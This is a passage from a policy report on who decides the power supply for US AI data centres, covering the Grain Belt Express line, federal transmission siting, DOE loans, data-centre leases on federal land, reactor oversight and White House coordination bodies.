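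The commissioners agreed that the line was needed, finding that it would improve reliability and probably lower energy costs for Kansas customers. They approved the western part but unanimously rejected the route east of US Highway 77, which would have crossed the tallgrass prairie of the Flint Hills, and told Evergy to study another (KCUR, *Kansas utility regulators stop transmission line path through endangered grasslands*, 2026). Ranchers and oil and gas operators had testified against the rejected route. SPP cannot overrule the commission, and the approved part does not reach Oklahoma.

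### The Grain Belt Express

The Grain Belt Express, a power line planned by Invenergy, has been in state proceedings for more than a decade. It would run 800 miles from Ford County in south-west Kansas through Missouri and nine Illinois counties to Indiana. The line would use direct current, which loses less power over long distances than the alternating current in ordinary lines, and could carry 5,000 MW, enough for about sixteen data centres of 300 MW. Its reported cost was $7 billion in early 2025 and $11 billion a year later.

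The Grain Belt line would link the SPP, MISO and PJM grid regions, as well as a cooperative network in Missouri. DOE has estimated that transmission capacity between SPP and MISO may need to grow by up to 1,000% to meet demand in 2035. The Grain Belt is a merchant line, so its developer pays for it and recovers the money from customers who sign contracts, not from everyone in a region. Thirty-nine municipal utilities in Missouri have signed contracts.

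Kansas approved the route of the Grain Belt Express line in 2013 and in 2023 let the developer build it in two phases, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves construction of Grain Belt line in two phases* (2023). Missouri's regulators refused permission in 2015 and 2017 and granted it in 2019. The original design would have carried 4,000 MW and delivered only a small part of it in Missouri. Invenergy enlarged the line and promised half the power to Missouri, and the state's regulators approved the new version in October 2023, as KCUR's *Grain Belt Express, which will transport clean energy to Missouri* (2023) reported.

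Approval also let Invenergy ask courts to make owners sell the right to cross their land. By February 2025 it had filed nearly 40 such petitions in Missouri, according to KCUR's *Grain Belt Express files dozens of eminent domain petitions in Missouri* (2025). One Missouri county refused to let the line cross its roads. A state appeals court ruled that the county could regulate the crossings but could not use that power to block the line, according to news coverage collected by Grain Belt Express.

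Illinois took the longest. In 2018 a court cancelled the developer's permit because the company was not a public utility under state law. The legislature passed a law in 2021 with a provision written for this one project, and regulators issued a new permit in March 2023. An appeals court cancelled that permit in 2024 because Invenergy had not shown that it could pay for the line. This would have been hard to show, since lenders and customers usually wait until a project has its permits. On 23 January 2026 the state's Supreme Court restored the permit 6–0, accepting that large projects normally raise their money after getting permits, according to Shaw Local's *State high court rejects challenge to wind-generated transmission line* (2026). The ruling dealt only with financing, according to OK Energy Today's *Illinois Supreme Court Sides With Grain Belt Express Developer* (2026), though opponents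 had also argued that the 2021 provision broke the state constitution's limits on laws that favour one party.

On 25 November 2024, under President Biden, DOE conditionally committed to guarantee up to $4.9 billion of debt for the first phase of Grain Belt Express, a 2,500 MW line through Kansas into Missouri. The guarantee would have covered $4.4 billion in principal and $470 million in interest, according to the Department of Energy's *LPO Announces Conditional Commitment to Grain Belt Express* (2024). The government would have repaid the lenders if the developer defaulted, which would have made borrowing cheaper. Before the guarantee could take effect, DOE had to finish an environmental review, and the developer had to meet financial and legal conditions.

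The department withdrew the commitment on 23 July 2025, saying that the conditions were unlikely to be met and that it was "not critical for the federal government to have a role" (Department of Energy, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had pressed the administration to drop the project. The White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for more transmission capacity, on the day of the withdrawal (Latitude Media, *How the Grain Belt Express lost its LPO loan*).

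The project continued after losing the guarantee. Invenergy has hired contractors for the first 530 miles and aimed to start construction in 2026, according to ENR's *Invenergy Picks Quanta Services, Kiewit for $7B Midwest Transmission Line Project Work*. By June 2026, the project had lasted through three presidential terms without carrying any electricity. That month, Invenergy placed its first order for the line's wire and expected to need up to 12,500 miles of it by 2029, according to Wirenet's *First Prysmian cable order for major U.S. transmission project*.

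| Body | What it decided | What a refusal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions in Kansas, Missouri, Illinois and Indiana | Public need and the route | Stop the line in that state, and so cut it in two or shorten it |
| State courts | Whether the permits were lawful | Cancel a permit, as Illinois courts did in 2018 and 2024 |
| Missouri counties | Road crossings | Delay the line, but not block it |
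| DOE | The loan guarantee | Make borrowing more expensive |
| Grid operators | Terms for connecting to their networks | Delay the connections or make them more expensive |
| FERC | Rates and terms of service | Keep the developer from selling service on the terms it wants |
| Customers and lenders | Contracts and finance | Leave the project without money |

None of these bodies could have required Invenergy, or anyone else, to build the line. But the Missouri utility Ameren wants to build a line of nearly 30 miles that would eventually connect to the Grain Belt, and its project manager said federal regulation required the company to develop it. KBIA's *Farm Bureau, landowners raise concerns over proposed mid-Missouri powerline* (2026) reports that Ameren still needs the state's permission and land from 94 owners. The Missouri Farm Bureau, which opposes the Grain Belt, calls the connecting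 line premature because the main line does not exist.

### Federal siting power before December 2026

In 2005 Congress tried to limit the states' ability to block important lines by adding section 216 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, DOE studies grid congestion every three years and may designate a National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor, an area where a shortage of lines harms consumers. Inside a corridor, FERC may issue a construction permit if a state lacks the authority to approve a line or has not acted within a year. This is called FERC's "backstop" power because the company must normally go to the state first. To issue a permit, FERC must find, among other things, that the line serves the public interest and would significantly reduce congestion. A permit holder can use federal courts to obtain private land.

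Two appeals courts soon made the power almost useless. FERC had read the phrase "withheld approval for more than 1 year" to include cases in which a state said no. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit ruled in *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* that a state that rejects an application has acted on it, so FERC could step in when a state was slow but not when it refused. DOE had meanwhile designated two large corridors, one in the mid-Atlantic states and one in the Southwest. In 2011 the federal appeals court in San Francisco cancelled both in *California Wilderness Coalition v. Department of Energy* because DOE had not properly consulted the states or studied the environmental effects. That left no corridor in which FERC could use its remaining authority.

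The 2021 infrastructure law reversed the first of these rulings by letting FERC issue a permit after a state has denied an application. The law also lets DOE designate corridors where it expects congestion, not only where congestion already exists. FERC adopted procedures for the new power in May 2024. A company would still have to wait a year after applying to the state before it could begin the federal process.

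DOE then had to designate a corridor. In May 2024 it published ten candidates, one of which followed much of the Grain Belt's route. It dropped that candidate in December and kept three others, but had not designated any of them when Biden left office. Without a corridor, Invenergy could not ask FERC for a permit when the Illinois appeals court cancelled its state permit. If DOE had designated one, Invenergy might have had another way to get approval, though probably with lawsuits over the corridor and the permit. Section 216 would still not have let FERC force a company to build. The 2026 permitting law has since changed the federal rules on siting and planning.

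### Speed to Power and federal loans

DOE has had more success with funding than with corridors. On 18 September 2025, eight weeks after it withdrew the Grain Belt guarantee, it launched the Speed to Power initiative to get large power plants and lines built sooner for AI and manufacturing. It first asked utilities, states, developers and large customers which projects could proceed quickly and what obstacles they faced. DOE wanted projects that would allow 3 to 20 GW of new demand and was interested in new lines of at least 1,000 megavolt-amperes (roughly 1,000 MW) between regions, according to Enerdata's *The US DOE launches initiative to unleash up to 20 GW*. The Grain Belt would be about five times that minimum.

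The initiative's main grant programme, SPARK, offers $1.9 billion for improving existing lines. Much of this is reconductoring, in which a utility keeps the route but replaces the wire with one that can carry more power. Utilities can usually do this much faster than build a new line, because they already have the land and the state has accepted the route. DOE has since awarded $1.9 billion to advanced transmission projects, according to Utility Dive's *Transmission*.

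DOE's loan office, now called Energy Dominance Financing, has far more available, with over $250 billion in loan authority, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). The table lists its largest commitments solely for power lines. The details come from Utility Dive (the five-state AEP guarantee), POWER Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear* (AEP Texas), the Department of Energy's *LPO Announces Conditional Commitment to PacifiCorp to Expand Transmission* (2025), and Patel's *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link* (2026).

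| Borrower | Project | Maximum sum | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP, five states | Rebuilding about 5,000 miles of line | $1.6 billion | Closed, October 2025 |
| AEP Texas | About 100 projects | $3.26 billion | Closed, July 2026 |
| PacifiCorp | New and rebuilt lines in Idaho, Oregon, Utah and elsewhere | $3.52 billion | Conditional offer, January 2025 |
| Wyoming Intertie | A 106-mile link of 1.8 GW between the eastern and western grids | $2.8 billion | Conditional offer, November 2026 |
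| Grain Belt Express | First phase, Kansas to Missouri | $4.9 billion | Withdrawn, July 2025 |

The two closed loans total $4.86 billion, almost exactly what DOE had offered the Grain Belt. They went to established utilities, which can recover the cost from customers under regulated rates, while a merchant developer has no such guarantee of income. AEP expects the first loan's cheaper borrowing to save its customers about $275 million over the loan's life, according to Axios' *DOE closes $1.6 billion transmission loan guarantee for utility giant* (2025). That loan also began as an offer in Biden's last days, so the change of president does not by itself explain why DOE abandoned the Grain Belt.

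The Wyoming project is an exception to DOE's preference for existing routes. The eastern and western grids run separately, and the few links between them can carry very little power. DOE can make such a link cheaper to finance, but it cannot give the developer a route.

### Whether one body should plan the grid

People who want central planning argue that a power line's costs and benefits often fall in different places. A line from Kansas to Indiana may lower prices at both ends, while a farmer in Missouri loses part of a field. Missouri's commission answers to Missourians, so it has little reason to count savings in Indiana. Regional planners have a similar problem with lines between regions, because no region wants to pay for a line that mostly helps its neighbour. A national planner could count all the benefits and spread the cost accordingly. It could also place lines where several companies'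 data centres will need them, which no single company has a reason to do.

Supporters often point to natural gas. Congress gave FERC the power to approve interstate pipelines, so a gas company crossing the same four states would apply for one certificate covering the whole route, and could use it to obtain land. But private companies decide which pipelines to propose, and FERC only decides whether to approve them, so the comparison supports a single federal approval for power lines more than it supports a national plan. Even with a FERC certificate, states can obstruct a pipeline by refusing water permits.

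One argument for regional planning is that it draws on local knowledge. MISO's engineers know which substations are overloaded, and the Kansas commission heard from people who live along the route. Customers may also be more willing to pay for lines that their own states helped choose. Missouri's long resistance to the Grain Belt line won the state half of the line's power. Supporters of a federal planner can answer that this bargain took years and that Illinois then added several more years of delay.

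Forecasts are a problem for planners at any level, but a mistake in a national plan would be larger. A federal planner relying on the early forecast for Texas might have committed money to lines there before the governor's pause on new data centres lowered the forecast. Control by a single department could also make plans less stable, because lines take longer than a presidential term to build. DOE withdrew its offer of a guarantee to the Grain Belt only eight months after making it. An independent commission with a duty written into law might be steadier, though commissioners change too.

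Developers have built some long lines without a national planner. The private developer LS Power has begun work on a 285-mile line between Idaho and Nevada, the last part of a corridor that planners first envisioned in the 1980s. California's grid operator and two utilities agreed to share its capacity and costs. It should carry more than 2 GW when it opens in 2028, according to NS Energy's *Work begins on $1bn Southwest Intertie Project-North in US*. The North Plains Connector, which would join three grids, has support from DOE and utilities but still needs state approval, according to Canary Media's *This novel power line could link 3 grids across 3 time zones*.

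## Data centres and power plants on federal land

A data centre and its power plant can fit on a single site, whereas a long power line has to cross land that belongs to many owners. The federal government already owns some sites that are large enough, and since January 2025 two presidents have offered them to AI companies. In theory, one department could lease out a site, bring in a company to build the power plant and push the federal permits through together. That department would then be largely responsible for powering AI, at least on its own land.

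### Biden's order and Trump's replacement

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Joe Biden signed an order requiring DOE and the Defense Department each to identify at least three suitable sites by 28 February, if possible (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). The departments were to coordinate competitions to lease the sites and announce the winners by 30 June. The leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by 31 December 2027.

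The companies would have paid all the costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission and a fair market rent. They also had to secure enough new clean power to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour. This is much stricter than annual matching, which lets a company count surplus solar power from the afternoon against its demand at night. The Interior Department was to look for public land where the clean power plants could be built.

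The order gave three departments a common plan and deadlines, but its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, so neither FERC nor the NRC had to follow it. Interior did have to consult FERC's chair when choosing land for power plants. State regulators also kept their authority.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which does not require clean power or set a date by which data centres must operate. The Interior Department and DOE must consult the Commerce Department about which companies should receive their sites. The Defense Department leases its land separately, when its Secretary considers it necessary or desirable. Most of the new order's other provisions concern faster environmental reviews and financial support.

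### The Energy Department's sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) had already started work under Biden's order. On 3 April 2025, it named 16 possible sites (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, Department of Energy, 2025). It asked companies whether they were interested in the sites instead of holding the competition that Biden had scheduled for the end of March. In that request, DOE aimed for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027 (Department of Energy, 2025).

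After Trump's order, DOE chose four sites to offer to developers, according to *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Different parts of the department ran the competitions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, asked for proposals for Savannah River in September 2025, and DOE invited offers for Paducah in November. DOE announced developers for both sites in July 2026.

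The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio that is not one of those four sites. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* noted that Portsmouth was on the list of 16. DOE left it out of the next round, but it returned in March 2026 with a developer, SB Energy, and $33.3 billion of Japanese funding from a trade and investment agreement. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns most of SB Energy.

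The table compares the three projects. The Savannah River details come from MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, and the Paducah details come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The Portsmouth opening dates come from 정 (2026), *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*, a South Korean report on SB Energy's plan to sell shares.

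| Site | Developer | Data centre | New power supply | Progress and expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW, including at least 9.2 GW of gas | Ground broken March 2026; first 4.25 GW to open in stages from 2028 to 2030 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield (data centre), NextEra (power) | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Completion in 2031 |
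| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, gas first and nuclear later | Negotiating a lease |

None of the three expects to meet the 2027 goal. DOE took almost 16 months after listing its sites to choose a developer for Paducah, and NNSA has stressed that its choice of Amentum is not a final lease.

Little of Paducah's electricity supply comes with the land. Big Rivers Electric will supply power to a local cooperative, Jackson Purchase Energy, which will sell it to the data centre. Kentucky's utility commission must approve the agreement. DOE says the project will have electricity to spare for the region, but the gas plant's capacity exceeds the data centre's maximum demand by only 0.2 GW. If one large turbine broke down while the servers were busy, the site would have to use its batteries, which can store electricity for later but do not generate any, or draw on the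 grid.

DOE expects the cleanup of the Paducah site to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). A developer there will build next to demolition work and a large plume of polluted groundwater.

### Who decides what at Portsmouth

When the gas plant and data centre project in southern Ohio was announced, federal officials said it would stand on Department of Energy land (WYSU, *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) said it was leasing land at the old Portsmouth plant to an SB Energy affiliate for the data centre campus. In April, the department's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) also placed the data centre on leased land there.

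In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, an application for help with federal permits, SB Energy instead put the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site. It asked for help with a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and requested no permitting support from DOE. According to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), the company later told investors that it expected a substantial majority of the buildings to be off DOE property.

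As a landlord, DOE can set conditions in a lease and end it if the tenant breaks them, but it has no such power over a building on someone else's land. SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup and new power lines, and to cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies. If most of the campus can operate without the federal land, threatening to end the lease would put less pressure on the company to keep these promises.

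The plans cover 17 buildings with about 8 GW of computing capacity, all leased to an affiliate of OpenAI. DOE's figure of 10 GW probably also includes about 2 GW for cooling and other equipment. SB Energy had no data centres in operation when it prepared to sell shares in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the assets' future value to help SB Energy borrow. Companies and Japan are therefore providing most of the money, and DOE mainly provides some of the land.

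The first power plant would be a 1.77 GW gas plant on about 776 acres beside the DOE site. It would be "behind the meter", meaning it would supply the data centre directly instead of selling its output through the grid. The Ohio Power Siting Board, a state body, decides whether the plant may be built but has no authority over the data centre. The board scheduled a public hearing for 10 December 2026, according to O'Connell's *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*. A spokesman said the board's consensus was that state authority still applied to the project on federal land, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*.

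In some places a state has given the federal government exclusive jurisdiction over federal property, and much state law does not apply there. In Ohio, however, a developer needs the same approval for a power plant on or off the federal site. In November the Ohio Power Siting Board approved a 1,350 MW plant for a data centre in Fairfield County, far from any DOE site, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026).

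The first plant could supply less than half the power that the first nine buildings need for computing alone. SB Energy is planning a second plant of up to 5 GW, but until that opens the campus would need power from the grid. The utility AEP Ohio is to build new 765-kilovolt lines and four substations for $4.2 billion. In autumn 2026 it was still studying one of these lines and had not chosen a route. Farmers were already asking whether the utility would take land by eminent domain.

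SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised in August that the company would pay for all the project's transmission, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). DOE says the company and AEP Ohio will also agree on a separate rate, so that the campus pays for new plants and lines whether or not it uses the power. DOE cannot put this arrangement into effect without state regulators and FERC.

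| Part of the project | Who provides it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | DOE and private owners | DOE, for its own land only |
| First gas plant | An SB Energy project company | Ohio Power Siting Board; Ohio's environmental agency for air pollution |
| Power lines | AEP Ohio, with SB Energy paying | Ohio Power Siting Board for the route |
| Gas supply | Pipeline company | FERC, if the pipeline is interstate |
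| Building on wetlands and streams | SB Energy | Army Corps; Ohio's environmental agency |
| Electricity rates | AEP Ohio | State utility commission; FERC for transmission |

This project has a federal coordinator, the Permitting Council, an agency that Congress created in 2015. In June the council accepted the campus into its FAST-41 programme, according to its *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The council publishes a timetable for the federal reviews and presses agencies to keep to it. The Army Corps, not DOE, leads the federal permitting. Ohio's environmental agency must separately decide on water permits because the work would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to Salley's *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (2026).

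Ohio's election may matter more than any of these timetables. Amy Acton, who campaigned on a "conditional moratorium" on data centres, takes office as governor on 11 January 2027. State agency directors hold five of the siting board's seven voting seats, and she will appoint their successors, according to Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. The board must still hear evidence after the December hearing, so her appointees may decide on the first plant. She wants data centres to invest in their own generation, as SB Energy plans to do. However, she would prioritise low-cost, carbon-free power, and the project relies mainly on gas.

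The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated a groundbreaking at Portsmouth on 20 March. Seven months later Salley found permit applications and an approval for managing stormwater during construction, but no record that full-scale construction had begun.

### Air permits for gas turbines

Gas turbines burn fuel at temperatures high enough to turn nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The developer of a large new plant must install the best available pollution controls to get an air permit in an area that meets the national air standards, and must use computer models to show that the plant will not cause a violation. In an area that already fails the standards, the controls are stricter and the developer must also obtain matching cuts in pollution from other sources. Biden's order therefore favoured sites in areas that were not at risk of persistently failing the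 standards.

These requirements also apply on federal land. Section 118 of the Clean Air Act makes federal facilities follow state and local air rules, and private companies on leased land must follow them too. Trump's order directs EPA to change the national rules to speed up large data centres, but states would still issue the permits.

State air agencies have less freedom than siting boards to refuse a project. Ohio's agency said in September 2026 that it "must issue" an air permit for a steel mill because the application met the regulations, according to WYSO's *Ohio EPA green lights construction for Cleveland-Cliffs' $1B project* (2026). Residents can challenge a developer's emission estimates, but the agency cannot refuse a permit because residents dislike data centres. The siting board considers more broadly whether a plant is in the public interest, but local opposition does not bind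 it. In November, voters in the village of Ashville rejected a deal with a data-centre developer by 1,469 to 331. The board approved an 800 MW gas plant for the site 16 days later.

### Two ways to approve a reactor

A reactor on federal land may have a different safety regulator from one on private land. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, but DOE can approve reactors that it owns or that contractors run on its behalf, and the military can have its own reactors without an NRC licence.

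Congress created this division in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, and critics thought one agency should not do both. The NRC took over safety regulation of commercial reactors, while DOE's predecessor kept the research. The 1974 law also requires an NRC licence for certain government demonstration reactors, including those that supply power to a utility's system.

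In 2025 Trump directed DOE to use its own authority to approve privately funded reactors on its sites, including those that would power AI facilities. DOE cited that order when it chose its four data-centre sites. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026), companies in the administration's wider nuclear programme tested four small reactors for the first time by 4 July 2026, including some in Idaho and Utah. Running a 1 GW data centre all year would require far more than these first tests achieved.

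Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the same broadcaster that he had no confidence in DOE's oversight. Besides speed, he is concerned that if DOE leases the land, wants the data centre built and also decides whether the reactor is safe, it holds both of the roles that Congress separated in 1974. Supporters can answer that DOE has overseen reactors at its laboratories for decades, and that one department controlling both the land and the reactor would be easier to hold responsible for delay. Concentrating this power in DOE makes it a better owner but removes an independent check.

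Amentum plans to start with gas and move to nuclear power at Savannah River, which may test the boundary between DOE's and the NRC's authority over reactors. A private reactor that sold power to a commercial data centre would look much like the reactors the NRC licenses. DOE would have a stronger claim if it owned the reactor or if the reactor mainly served its own work. Similarly, on a military base, a reactor that powers the base is easier to call military than one that powers a tenant's AI servers.

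Oak Ridge comes closest to having one federal owner for everything. DOE owns the site, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the area's electricity, sets its own rates without a state commission's approval. In December 2025 DOE chose the Authority and another company to share up to $800 million for small reactors in Tennessee and Michigan, according to the department. But the Authority has its own board and needs NRC licences for its reactors, so three federal bodies would control the land, the electricity and the reactor's safety.

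DOE has also sought states' consent for sites where it wants to concentrate the nuclear industry. On 1 December 2026 it announced that it would draft agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to host campuses that would make and reprocess nuclear fuel and might also include reactors and data centres. No agreement is final. Idaho is still negotiating, and its governor, Brad Little, has told Energy Secretary Chris Wright that he objects to disposing of spent fuel above the state's main aquifer.

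### Interior and Defense lease separately

Under Biden's order, clean power plants on Interior's land were meant to supply data centres on DOE and Defense land. Under Trump's order, each department can lease land to its own developers. Interior grants rights of way for power plants and lines under the laws for public land. Defense uses a military leasing statute that normally limits leases to five years and lets the Secretary revoke them. The Secretary can waive both terms for national defence or the public interest, and a developer borrowing billions of dollars would need both waivers.

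The Defense Department has offered 12 sites for data centres. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared them with 17 DOE sites and modelled the cost of powering a 1 GW data centre at 31 locations, including private ones. Nearly every federal site lacked enough existing generation. The energy infrastructure for a 1 GW data centre would cost about as much as building the data centre itself. RAND therefore recommended that agencies compare the cost of power at different sites before offering them, and that they plan energy and construction together instead of leaving energy until after a company wins the lease.

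Biden's order required Defense to coordinate its offers with DOE, but Trump's does not. In practice, the two departments compete for developers that can finance a very large data centre and obtain scarce turbines and transformers. Developers may gain from the choice of sites, but if both departments offer land near the same substation, neither has to check whether the grid could serve both projects. Cabinet members do cooperate on particular deals. The Energy, Commerce and Interior Secretaries all went to Ohio for the Portsmouth announcement.

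The Interior Department may have the best land for data centres and power plants, though it has received the least attention. RAND found that sites in the Southwest performed best in most of its scenarios, and Interior manages much of the public land in Nevada, Arizona and New Mexico. Portsmouth and the four sites that DOE selected are all outside the Southwest.

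## White House coordination: councils, orders and a voluntary pledge

Interior, Energy and Defense lease their land separately, but all three Secretaries answer to the president. Since February 2025 they have also sat on the same White House council. The president can give departments common priorities, settle disputes between them and dismiss their heads, so he comes closer than any single agency to authority over the whole problem. But Congress and the states gave many decisions to bodies outside his departments, and he has spread his work on AI and energy across several offices.

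### The National Energy Dominance Council

President Trump created the National Energy Dominance Council by executive order on 14 February 2025. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum chairs it, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is vice chair. The order, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025), names 17 other members, including the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, the head of EPA and the White House budget director. It does not name the chairs of FERC or the NRC, though the president may add the heads of other agencies. The named members can lease land, lend money and issue some permits, but none regulates transmission or licenses commercial reactors.

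The council's functions are to advise, recommend and consult, and *White House officially launches national energy council* (Lefebvre, 2025) calls it an advisory body. Trump gave it 100 days to advise him on what each agency could do under its existing powers to produce more energy, such as adding electricity capacity, reopening closed power plants and bringing small reactors into service. It also had to recommend a national strategy with long-range goals. Agencies must give the council information when the chair reasonably asks, but this duty does not cover the private utilities that know where the grid has spare capacity. The order set no budget or size for the staff and left every agency's legal authority unchanged.

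Its mandate also does not match the task of powering AI. The order mentions AI once, as one of several benefits of producing more energy, and does not mention data centres. Its list of the country's energy resources includes coal, gas, uranium, flowing water and geothermal heat but leaves out wind and solar. The council has no specific duty to get data centres connected on time or to keep household bills fair.

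The council has had more influence than these powers suggest because its leaders run two large departments. In January 2026 Burgum and Wright joined the PJM governors in a statement calling for an emergency auction. EPA (2026) later said that the council had "secured an agreement" to bring about more than $15 billion of new generation, but the law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit Ratepayer Protection* that the statement "urged" PJM to file changes to its rules. By autumn 2026, PJM had not opened the auction.

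An executive order created the council, so a later president could abolish it with another. A draft House bill from Rep. Buddy Carter's office, the *National Energy Dominance Act* (2025), would have written the council into law with the same chair and vice chair.

### The science office, the AI adviser and the Permitting Council

Three other bodies do related work. One is the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Michael Kratsios was its director when technology companies came to the White House in March 2026, according to Gillmore (2026), in *Trump, Tech Companies Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Under a July 2025 order on data-centre permits, agencies must tell the office which of their existing loans, grants and other support could help data centres, but the agencies still decide who gets the money.

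Trump also has an AI adviser, informally called the "AI czar". The investor David Sacks held the post until March 2026, when he resigned and became co-chair of a council of outside science advisers, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. On 4 October Trump gave the role to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton leads a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

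Trump's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), gave the force no energy task and named no energy official among its leaders. The force's closest link to electricity is its duty to coordinate the government's dealings with "Critical Infrastructure Providers", which could include utilities. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. According to The Indian Express, which cites The Wall Street Journal, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The report could recommend a larger energy role for the force, but its assigned subject is mainly AI itself, not its power supply.

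The Permitting Council, which coordinates federal reviews of the Portsmouth campus, has the most practical job of the three. Its executive director can list a data-centre project as a "transparency project", which puts the timetable for its federal reviews on a public website. An eligible project can then become a "covered project", which brings closer supervision of its schedule. The council cannot issue another agency's permit.

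| Body | Leader | Work related to data-centre power | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Energy Dominance Council | Doug Burgum | Advises on producing more energy and speeding up permits | Its own recommendations |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios (March 2026) | Collects information on federal financial support | Its own advice |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | None that Trump named | Its own recommendations |
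| Permitting Council | An executive director | Publishes and tracks review timetables | Which eligible projects it lists |

### Biden's task force and the July 2025 order

Biden's White House had a body that dealt more directly with the problem, the Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure. It set up the task force in September 2024, after a meeting with executives of AI companies and utilities. The president's economic and national security staffs and the deputy chief of staff's office led it. The task force was to help agencies prioritise data centres and to identify any new powers that Congress would need to grant. At the same time, the administration asked the Permitting Council to set timelines for data-centre reviews, the Army Corps of Engineers to find existing general permits that would suit data centres, and DOE to form a team to advise developers on loans and grants.

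Biden's task force and Trump's energy council are both coordinating bodies, but the task force dealt with data centres, while the council deals with fuel and electricity in general. The task force had only four months before Biden left office, so its effect is hard to judge. Its most lasting contribution may have been its methods, because Trump's order of July 2025 used several of the same tools.

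That order, published in the Federal Register, covers AI data centres needing more than 100 MW and the infrastructure they depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines and chips. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, or if it protects national security. The Secretary of Defense, Interior, Commerce or Energy can also designate a project.

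The president can direct how agencies use the discretion Congress has given them, and most of the order does this. Agencies had ten days to identify types of work that could skip a detailed environmental review because they normally do little harm. The Army Corps had 180 days to consider whether data centres needed their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and rivers. The Interior and Commerce departments were to assess the effects of common construction work on endangered species for ten years at a time, so that they would not have to repeat the assessment for each project.

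The order also limits when federal money triggers an environmental review. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies should presume that it does not give them enough control over the project to require a review. For example, a $1 billion federal loan for a $3 billion gas plant would not normally trigger one. The plant would still need a review if another federal decision, such as a wetlands permit, required it. A court could also reject the presumption, because a statute defines the "major Federal action" that requires a review.

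Any changes EPA makes to its pollution rules under the order must still go through public comment and survive any court challenge. EPA has published an interactive map that shows developers whether EPA, the state, a tribe or a local agency issues each environmental permit in a selected place.

Trump could not use the order to appropriate money, create a tax credit or change a state's decision on a power plant. The Commerce Department was to launch an initiative that might offer loans, grants or agreements to buy a project's output, but the order made all its provisions subject to available funds. It did not mention FERC, retail rates or who should pay for the grid. It put no one in charge. It gave tasks to nine federal bodies but none to the National Energy Dominance Council, which was then five months old.

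### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The president has no power over retail electricity rates, so the White House turned to voluntary promises on electricity bills. Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March. The table lists the five promises in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) and what each leaves open.

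| Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost | When the new supply must start |
| Pay for all new delivery infrastructure that the data centre requires | Who decides which upgrades the data centre caused |
| Pay for power and equipment whether used or not | The rate, which the company must negotiate with utilities and states |
| Hire locally and train workers | How many people |
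| Work with grid operators and offer backup generators during shortages | When this is "possible" |

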